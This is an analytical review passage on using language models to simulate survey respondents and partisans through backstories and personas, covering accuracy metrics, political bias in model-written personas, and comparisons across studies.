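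The subversion gap is the difference between what people expect of the other party and what its members say about themselves. It was 0.445 for Democrats and 0.398 for Republicans, apparently with the four answer options rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

With interview backstories, the simulated gap for Democrats ranged from 0.193 with Llama to 0.405 with Qwen2.5. For Republicans, it ranged from 0.158 with Llama to 0.374 with Qwen2. Llama with Bio prompts produced the smallest gaps, 0.140 for Democrats and 0.124 for Republicans. Every base model got the direction of the gap right, but most underestimated how much people misjudge each other.

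Interview backstories on Qwen2 gave the lowest distances, 0.086 for Democrats and 0.069 for Republicans. But plain QA prompts did almost as well on that model, at 0.089 and 0.081. Demographic prompts gave the highest distances with any base model, 0.205 for Democrats and 0.235 for Republicans.

### Guesses about the other party's feelings

In a 2018 survey by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 533 Democrats and 520 Republicans rated how warmly they felt towards each party, and guessed how warmly members of the other party felt towards both parties. They answered on a slider from 1 to 100, which Kang and colleagues divided into five equal bands from "very cold" to "very warm".

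The meta-perception gap compares these guesses with the other party's actual ratings. It is positive if people exaggerate, for example if Republicans think Democrats dislike them more than Democrats really do. The table shows the gap for Republicans, which was 1.18 among real people.

| Model | QA | Bio | Anthology | Interview backstories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
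| Mixtral-8x22B | 2.92 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.77 | −0.84 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.45 | 3.71 | 2.13 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

Two answers on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, so the gap probably combines the ratings of both parties.

With Llama, all three kinds of demographic prompt reversed the survey's main finding, and simulated partisans of both parties expected the other side to be friendlier than it was. With QA prompts, both Qwen models exaggerated the Republican gap almost fourfold. Both kinds of backstory produced gaps in the right direction with every model, and interview backstories came within 0.2 of the human figure with four of the five models. With Qwen2, interview backstories produced a gap more than twice the human one, and Anthology's result was closer.

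Interview backstories gave distances of 0.031 to 0.170 for Democrats and 0.079 to 0.180 for Republicans. QA prompts gave the worst distances, 0.217 for Democrats on Mixtral and 0.293 for Republicans on Qwen2.5.

### The right gap with too little disagreement

Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, with a more elaborate procedure called a generative agent. GPT-4o first read an interview backstory and, in the role of a political scientist, wrote observations about the speaker. It then considered why the speaker might choose each answer and predicted which answer was most likely.

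On party traits, the agent came closer to the human gaps than any base model, with 1.26 for Democrats and 1.49 for Republicans. Its answers were nonetheless unrealistic, as Cohen's d shows. This common measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

d = difference between the averages / pooled standard deviation

Dividing the gap by d therefore gives the spread.

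| Ratings of Democrats | Gap | Cohen's d | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o agent | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral with interview backstories | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

The agent and Mixtral produced almost the same gap, but the agent's simulated people varied less than half as much within each party as real people do. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random Democrat would rate Democrats higher than a random Republican would in 94 per cent of pairs of real people, 99.5 per cent of the agent's pairs and 83 per cent of Mixtral's. The agent produced hardly any Democrats critical of their own party, and Mixtral produced too many.

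On the subversion survey, the agent's gap for Democrats nearly matched the human gap (0.460 against 0.445), but its d was 3.60 instead of 1.89. For Republicans, its d was 4.56. The agent rarely chose extreme answers such as "a lot more moral", and its answers were further from the human answers than those from interview backstories with most base models.

This narrow spread is unsurprising, since the prompt asks for each person's most likely answer. The comparison varies both the procedure and the assistant training, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from each.

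Newer chat models still have trouble with questions about parties. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) examined how simulated partisans responded to briefing material. On statements about the opposing party, such as that Democrats "just don't know enough", GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction to real people. On the same statements about their own party, they moved in the right direction but too far. Gemini's personas responded almost like people to statements about the opposing party but moved in the wrong direction on statements about their own. The paper attributes these errors to stored party stereotypes that override the briefing. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Still, a model that passes a test about one party may fail the same test about the other.

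### How large the improvement is

Kang and colleagues claim in their abstract an improvement of up to 87 per cent in Wasserstein distance. The largest reduction for any one model in the results for the three surveys is 81 per cent, for Democrats' answers in the meta-perception survey on Qwen2.5. The distance there fell from 0.163 with QA prompts to 0.031 with interview backstories.

QA was by far the worst prompt in that case. Bio prompts scored a distance of 0.061, and Anthology's stories, the best alternative, scored 0.058. Interview backstories reduced the distance by 47 per cent relative to Anthology's stories.

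Across the 30 such comparisons (three surveys, five base models and two parties), the median reduction relative to the best alternative is about 10 per cent. Comparing with the best alternative is a strict standard, but the median represents the typical gain better than the maximum does.

The improvement was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. Interview backstories gave the lowest distance in all 15 comparisons for Democrats, with a median reduction of 18 per cent, but in only 10 of 15 for Republicans, with a median reduction of 5 per cent. The paper's statement that they consistently give the lowest distances for both parties is therefore wrong. For Republicans' ratings of party traits on Qwen2.5, Anthology's stories gave a distance of 0.083 and interview backstories 0.140. On the subversion survey with Llama, even plain QA prompts gave a lower distance for Republicans (0.152)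 than interview backstories did (0.164).

Kang and colleagues relate the weaker Republican results to earlier findings that language models reflect liberal attitudes more accurately than conservative ones. Longer backstories evidently don't remove that difference.

### More, longer and cleaner stories

The researchers varied the features of the stories one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using the meta-perception survey and Mistral-Small. Increasing the number of stories from 2,500 to about 41,000 steadily reduced the distance, especially for Democrats.

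The distance also fell as the stories grew from an average of 598 words to 2,107, using one, two, five and then all ten interview questions. But the question about political views is the sixth, so if the shorter interviews used the questions in order, only the longest stories included an answer to it. The benefit may therefore come from the added political content rather than from length.

Screening the interview answers with a critic model had the clearest effect, lowering the distance by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. If the main results used the screened stories, the unscreened ones must have scored about 0.13 and 0.23. The longer interviews would then have been worse without screening than Anthology, the method they were meant to improve on, whose shorter, hand-checked stories scored 0.102 and 0.138.

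Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that a persona's story must be consistent. But the published critic prompts mainly target stray text, so the result may instead show how much damage stray text does.

### Surveys without a party theme

Interview backstories may not be especially good at conveying how groups see each other. Results in the paper's appendix suggest that they help at least as much on other subjects, namely food and biomedical issues (ATP wave 34) and artificial intelligence and human enhancement (wave 99).

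| Prompt | Mistral-Small, Wave 34 | Mistral-Small, Wave 99 | Qwen2.5-72B, Wave 34 | Qwen2.5-72B, Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.240 | 0.196 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| Bio | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.178 |
| Anthology | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| Interview backstories | 0.112 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.019 |

Interview backstories reduced the distance by 18 to 67 per cent compared with the best alternative, a larger reduction than they typically made on the party surveys. They seem to improve survey answers in general, not group perceptions in particular.

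Qwen2.5's 0.019 is remarkably low. The Anthology study reported a human split-half floor of 0.081 for Wave 99, or about 0.02 after dividing by the four steps of the scale. If the two studies' figures are comparable, the simulation reached the floor. No other result in the paper comes as close, and Qwen2.5's training data may have included the published answers.

The appendix also divides the subversion results for Qwen2 by race, age, education and gender. Interview backstories gave the lowest distance for all nine groups, at 0.051 to 0.068. Compared with QA prompts, they reduced the difference between people aged 65 or older and people under 50 from 0.028 to 0.017. But these groups contain both Democrats and Republicans, whose errors can cancel out. That may be why Anthology's stories beat QA prompts in at least eight of the nine groups, even though they did worse than QA prompts for each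 party separately with the same model.

### Sharing money with the other party

The same research group has since used these backstories to simulate decisions instead of opinions. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates two economic games. In the dictator game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the player sends, and the stranger may return some of it. The player knows only which party the stranger supports.

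The researchers compared their simulations with four human experiments from 2014 to 2019. They measured partisan bias as the amount players gave to members of their own party minus the amount they gave to members of the other party. There were 24 comparisons, one for each combination of three base models, four experiments and two parties. Interview backstories came closer to the human bias than QA, Bio and Portray prompts in at least 20 of them. The exact number is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which party two of the results belong to.

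Backstories alone were not enough. Every method in the main comparison also included a line of dialogue stating what year it is, and consistency filtering, which repeats the persona's identity and group membership during the simulation and removes implausible answers. The table shows the effect of these two additions on Mistral-Small with interview backstories, averaged over the two parties.

| Experiment | Real people | Backstory only | With year | With consistency filtering | With both |
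|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.75 |

Together, the additions brought the simulated bias very close to the human bias. Stating the year without filtering made the match worse in two of the four experiments, although the paper says either addition helped in both dictator games. Reminding a persona of its party may also increase partisan bias directly, whether or not it makes the persona more consistent. A stronger test would apply the same settings to an experiment whose results the researchers hadn't yet seen.

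Simulated players can show a realistic partisan bias and still give unrealistic amounts. In the 2014 dictator game, simulated Republicans gave $3.95 to other Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats, while real Republicans gave $3.21 and $2.56. The gap between the two amounts was similar (57 cents simulated, 65 cents real), but the simulated players gave 74 cents too much to Republicans and 82 cents too much to Democrats. The main comparison covers only averages, so it can't show whether simulated players varied as much as real ones.

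Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to study why partisan bias in the dictator game was much larger in the 2019 human experiment than in the 2014 one. The 2019 researchers suspected that Americans had become more partisan, but the two experiments had also used different instructions and recruited different participants. The 2019 instructions ended by asking how much money the player wanted to send to the "REPUBLICAN" or "DEMOCRAT", in capital letters.

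A simulation can vary the instructions, the year and the participants separately. Switching from the 2014 to the 2019 instructions increased the bias by $1.18 on average, while changing the year increased it by $0.40 and changing the participants had almost no effect. In the trust game, the instructions also had a larger effect than the year (0.41 versus 0.16).

This is a useful hypothesis about the human experiments, but the simulation can't confirm it. The instructions are part of the task, while the year appears only in a short exchange before it. A model may respond strongly to capital letters and weakly to a date even if American politics really did change a lot between 2014 and 2019. Giving both sets of instructions to real people in the same year would measure the effect of the wording directly.

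## Whether longer and richer personas improve the simulation

Kang and colleagues got better results from longer backstories, although possibly only the longest ones covered politics. Other research groups have tested a wider range of extra detail, from invented life stories to people's real survey answers. The effect on the simulation's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of detail added.

Extra detail can fail to help for three reasons:

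- The details are uninformative. Knowing that someone plays the guitar hardly helps to predict their view of gun laws.
- The details are biased. The model that wrote them may have made too many people liberal, for example.
- The details are accurate and relevant, but the answering model ignores them or gives them too much weight.

Biased persona details shift the answers in one direction. Uninformative details don't help any prediction method, but details that a language model doesn't use can still help another method, such as a regression.

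### Elections simulated with invented details

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of the persona. They sampled 1,000 people for each US state from census data, then had six open, assistant-trained models expand their profiles into about a million personas of four types.

| Type of persona | Details | Where the details come from |
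|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census data |
| Objective tabular | Adds income, education, occupation and similar facts | A model chooses from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | Adds political affiliation, leisure preferences and similar traits | A model answers in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person | A model writes it with few restrictions |

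The researchers then asked models to vote as these people. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the meta personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona. With descriptive personas, every state voted Democratic in the simulation, although the Republican won the real election.

The most Republican states could only have changed sides if the error there was very large, although the simulated voters weren't necessarily unanimous, since winning a state takes only a majority. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. The same problem appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted, and prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference. The direction of the error depends on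 the model, since one exception, the chat model Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right.

The researchers also asked 20 questions on subjects such as consumer choices and entertainment. As the model-written share grew, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without eco-friendly features, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare with, so the results don't show which tastes were realistic.

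### How the writing model's outlook reaches the answer

One published persona is a 27-year-old Asian man with a degree from Columbia University, a job as a data analyst in Manhattan and an income of $185,000. He is also a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat. The census sample supplied at most his age, sex, race and state, so the model invented the facts that matter most for his vote.

Once the persona contains a party, even an unbiased answering model will pass on the writing model's error. Suppose that half of the real people with some profile vote Democratic, but the writing model makes 70 per cent of them Democrats. If the answering model follows the stated party 95 per cent of the time, the simulated Democratic share is

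0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

The result is 18 percentage points too high, even though the answering model treated both parties alike. In the earlier formula for backstories, the error is in P(S), the mix of stories.

The way researchers collect answers can greatly exaggerate a small lean. Li, Chen and colleagues had the model choose one answer per persona and counted the choices. If every description makes a Democratic vote 55 per cent likely and the model always gives the more likely answer, every persona votes Democratic.

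A writing model's optimism could have a similar effect without any mention of politics. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the personas through a sentiment analysis program and found that the text was more positive and more subjective when the models had written more of it. In the descriptions of people in Florida, words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent, while words about hardship were notably absent. A persona with no money worries may answer a question about the economy differently from one who struggles to pay the rent.

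The researchers think this positive tone helps explain the skewed answers, especially on social issues. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by rewriting the same descriptions in a neutral tone. Conservatives also talk about family and pride, so a positive tone doesn't by itself explain why the vote moved left. The invented party affiliations are a simpler explanation, at least for the personas that had them.

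The election results are strong evidence that invented details can be biased. They don't show that length itself makes the simulation worse, because the longer personas also contained more content chosen by a model.

### Detail and variety

One purpose of a backstory is to make simulated people differ from one another. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested how much detail this takes. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and the ethics of AI. They answered once without a persona and as 20 characters, each described at four levels of detail.

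| Depth | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| Role | One sentence with an occupation, such as an elementary school teacher |
| Basic | Adds name, age, race, gender and location |
| Mid | Adds education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning, for a total of about 60 words |
| Pro | Adds a life story of about 150 words, with experiences, values, routines and worries |

Yao measured variety by having another model break the answers into separate opinions, then calculating how far apart those opinions were in meaning. The one-sentence occupation produced most of the total gain in variety on most models. Adding basic demographics reduced variety on three of the seven models, and the further facts in the Mid description made almost no difference.

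The life story then increased variety on all seven models. This supports the idea that a narrative adds something a longer list of facts doesn't, even if a single sentence produces most of the increase. The models gave an average of 204 opinions per question with life stories, compared with 338 without a persona. But when Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, those from the life stories fell into 13 to 61 per cent more categories.

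Yao didn't compare the answers with human ones, so their greater variety doesn't show that they were more accurate. Twenty simulated people can disagree about things that nearly all real people agree on. The stories were also far shorter than the interview backstories, and all the models were chat models.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, recorded a model's internal activations while it answered as different personas, then measured the distance between the personas' average activations. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this distance fell from 14.38 with only age and gender to 5.90 with the richest descriptions. The model may blend many details into much the same generic person, though a smaller distance between activations doesn't necessarily mean more similar answers.

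The same researchers also compared personas on predictions about marketing and user behaviour. Predictions were right 61.80 per cent of the time with personas that gave only age and gender. With detailed profiles of a brand's ideal customer, they were right 52.66 per cent of the time when a model generated the profiles and 50.74 per cent when experts defined them. The experts' profiles did no better than the model's, so a bias specific to model-written text can't explain this result. However, an ideal customer differs from an average member of an age and gender group, so the personas differed in more than their amount of detail.

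### Removing each question's average

Real details should predict a particular person's answers better than invented ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* tested this with four collections of real survey answers. Before scoring the predictions, the researchers removed each question's average, because a model can look accurate just by predicting how people answer in general. In the following invented example, two people answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

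| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's answer | 90 | 10 |
| Ben's answer | 70 | 30 |
| Average of the two | 80 | 20 |
| Model's prediction for both | 80 | 20 |

The predictions explain 90 per cent of the variance among the four answers, although the model predicts the same answers for Anna and Ben. Subtracting each question's average leaves +10 and −10 for Anna, −10 and +10 for Ben, and zero for every prediction, so the model explains none of the differences between them.

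The paper's measure, de-meaned R², is the squared correlation between what remains of the answers and what remains of the predictions:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − question average) with (prediction − question average)]²

In the main test, GPT-4.1 predicted the answers of 1,728 people to 133 questions from 18 studies.

| Persona | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
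| Full record of the person's earlier surveys | 4.44% |

The full record covered psychological measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. It doubled the explained share of the differences between people, but that share was still below 5 per cent. For other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent. On a 100-point accuracy scale, GPT-4.1 with the full record scored 75.80, slightly less than giving everyone the average human answer (76.91).

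The measure is somewhat strict because, if a model's predictions for one question are all too high, subtracting the human average leaves that error in place and lowers the correlation. When the researchers subtracted the model's own averages from its predictions instead, the figure rose from 4.44 to 5.70 per cent, which is still low.

### Missing and unused information

No method can predict the part of an answer that changes from one occasion to the next. To estimate its size, *Item-Mean Surrogates* used another dataset, in which 2,057 people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After the researchers removed the question averages, 61.2 per cent of the variance was stable. Given these people's other answers, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28 per cent of the variance, or about 9 per cent of the stable part.

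The researchers also fitted a ridge regression, a linear method designed to cope with many variables, to the same records. It explained 15.35 per cent, about 10 percentage points more than the language model, so the records contained useful information that the language model didn't use. The comparison favours the regression, because it learned from other participants' answers to the same question, while the language model received no such examples.

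That still leaves about 46 points of stable variance that the regression couldn't explain from the records. A more flexible method might explain some of it, but most of the failure on this dataset seems to come from missing information. Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and reasoning may contain little information about how they would answer a particular question.

The results for different kinds of questions fit this explanation. On ten questions about support for government policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance specific to a person and question. On 29 other questions, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. It is unclear from the paper whether the personas held more relevant information on policy or the model was better at using it.

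These figures measure how well a model predicts individuals' answers, not how well it reproduces the spread of a group's answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but lowered the person-and-question variance it recovered from 4.31 to 1.71 points. A low de-meaned R² therefore isn't evidence against using backstories to reproduce a group's answers.

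### Details that come from the person

If most personas lack relevant information, the obvious remedy is to add what the person has already said about the subject. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried this with the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. They built personas from people's answers from before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's later answers. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questionnaires. In the last column, lower numbers mean the simulated answers to a question were distributed more like the human ones.

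| What the model received | Exact matches with the person's answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers closest in meaning to the questions | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Compared with personas containing only background facts, personas with real earlier answers brought the distributions 18 per cent closer to the human ones but raised the share of exact matches by only 2.4 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar gains.

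GPT-5.4 also wrote the summaries, so a model-written persona can help if it condenses a person's real answers. Jia and colleagues didn't check whether the summaries shifted people's politics. The personas also didn't preserve the way answers combine. When the researchers clustered real and simulated people by their answers, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common in most settings.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) used richer material, including two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. But on a similar measure in the dataset with repeated answers, predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6 per cent of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0 per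 cent for the language model. The 85 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show how much the interviews revealed about each person.

A single relevant fact can matter more than a long profile. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then gave their views again. Six models simulated each participant from demographic facts, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and the person's initial view.

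When given the real initial view, five of the six models made no systematic error in either direction. Their predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale, while the sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was off by an average of 0.90. All six models failed when they had to generate the initial view themselves. The demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy.

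People often kept their initial view after reading the comments, so a simulation given that view could get those cases right by repeating it. The models did worse at predicting changes. Their simulated answers changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts, and they couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. The experiment supports adding relevant facts, but it doesn't show that the models capture how people are persuaded.

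Some researchers have a model invent the relevant attitudes instead. In the security and privacy study by Li and colleagues (not the team that simulated elections), this substantially improved scores on tests of behaviour. The benefit for attitudes and for relationships between answers varied by model.

The scoring formula makes the improvement on behaviour hard to interpret. It uses only the ratio of a behaviour's rates in two experimental conditions. If 70 per cent of simulated people disclose something in one condition and 50 per cent in the other, the score is about 54 out of 100. A score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in real people, so personas that exaggerate the effect score higher than personas that get it right.

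### Accurate details that produce exaggerated partisans

A model can also give too much weight to real information. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies and let them interact on a simulated Twitter. Four small commercial and open chat models generated each persona's choices about what to share and whom to follow.

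The full personas included demographics, ideology, important issues, interests, party and past vote. They also described the person as hating any politician or organisation the respondent had rated 10 or below on a 100-point scale, and loving any rated 90 or above.

With these personas, the two parties separated almost completely. The researchers then removed, one by one, the love and hate statements, the party and the past vote, but kept the ideology and important issues. Ties between the parties became more common and approached the levels found in two studies of real Twitter networks. In one of those studies, 21.5 per cent of connections among US legislators crossed party lines.

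Legislators and people who follow politicians are poor stand-ins for ordinary users, and no version matched all the real-world figures. The experiment still isolates the effect of a few sentences, because the platform stayed the same. Removing the political statements from the instructions behind each persona's own decisions had a large effect, while removing them only from the public biographies that other personas saw had little effect.

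Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, or how prominent a fact is when someone makes a decision. A survey records what people think of a party but usually not how often they think about it. In a persona prompt, "You hate Donald Trump" is present at every decision, including which post to share. This would also explain why adding details about non-political preferences didn't reduce the polarisation. The researchers didn't test salience separately from other possible causes, and they had already exaggerated people's views by turning a low rating into hatred.

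The newer models that exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans in survey answers were also told each persona's party and ideology. Pohl and colleagues found the opposite error, too many neutral answers, with personas that contained no general political identity. The studies differed too much in topic and task to prove that the political statements caused these opposite errors. But a researcher who wants realistic partisans probably needs to control the strength of these statements, not just their number.

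### The reply from the backstory researchers

The argument for Anthology and the interview backstories is that base models, natural stories and demographic matching avoid many of these problems. Li, Chen and colleagues tested neither base models nor matched stories, so the Democratic sweep isn't direct evidence against Anthology. The sweep is consistent with Kang and colleagues' complaint that chat models keep writing about similar young professionals. The experiments on Anthology provide only some of the evidence needed to judge the argument for it.

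| Part of the reply | What the backstory researchers tested | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Base models give more realistic answers | Base versions came much closer to the survey than tuned versions of the same models | Whether this still holds for current models |
| Base models write less biased stories | They compared natural stories with stories that a tuned model wrote from profiles | The writing model, prompt and temperature all differed |
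| Matching corrects the mix of speakers | Matched stories gave lower distances than random ones on one survey wave | Traits that the researchers didn't match on may still be skewed |
| Stories beat short profiles | Stories usually gave lower distances on a small set of survey questions | How much comes from the narrative and how much from opinions in it |

The evidence is weakest on which kind of model should be used to write the stories. In Moon and colleagues' survey tests, a tuned model's stories gave lower distances from human responses than natural stories did with Mixtral, but not with Llama-3-70B, so using a base model to write the stories doesn't seem to be decisive.

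Matching on party would correct a surplus of Democrats like the one in the example above, but not an unrealistically cheerful account of each person's life.

The most favourable result for backstories comes from Yu and colleagues, whose matched stories beat demographic prompts on all three waves. *Item-Mean Surrogates* cites their platform, Anamnesis, as a way to improve response distributions. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, especially since one measures a group's answers and the other measures individuals.

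Anamnesis also lets users run the same survey with a short demographic description instead of a story. This makes it easier to test whether stories help on new questions, but not whether it matters which type of model writes them, because all the platform's ready-made stories come from base models. That test would require a base model and a tuned model to write equally long stories about people with the same demographics, and a single model to answer the survey using each set. If the tuned model's stories moved the vote further left than the base model's, that would support the central part of the reply.
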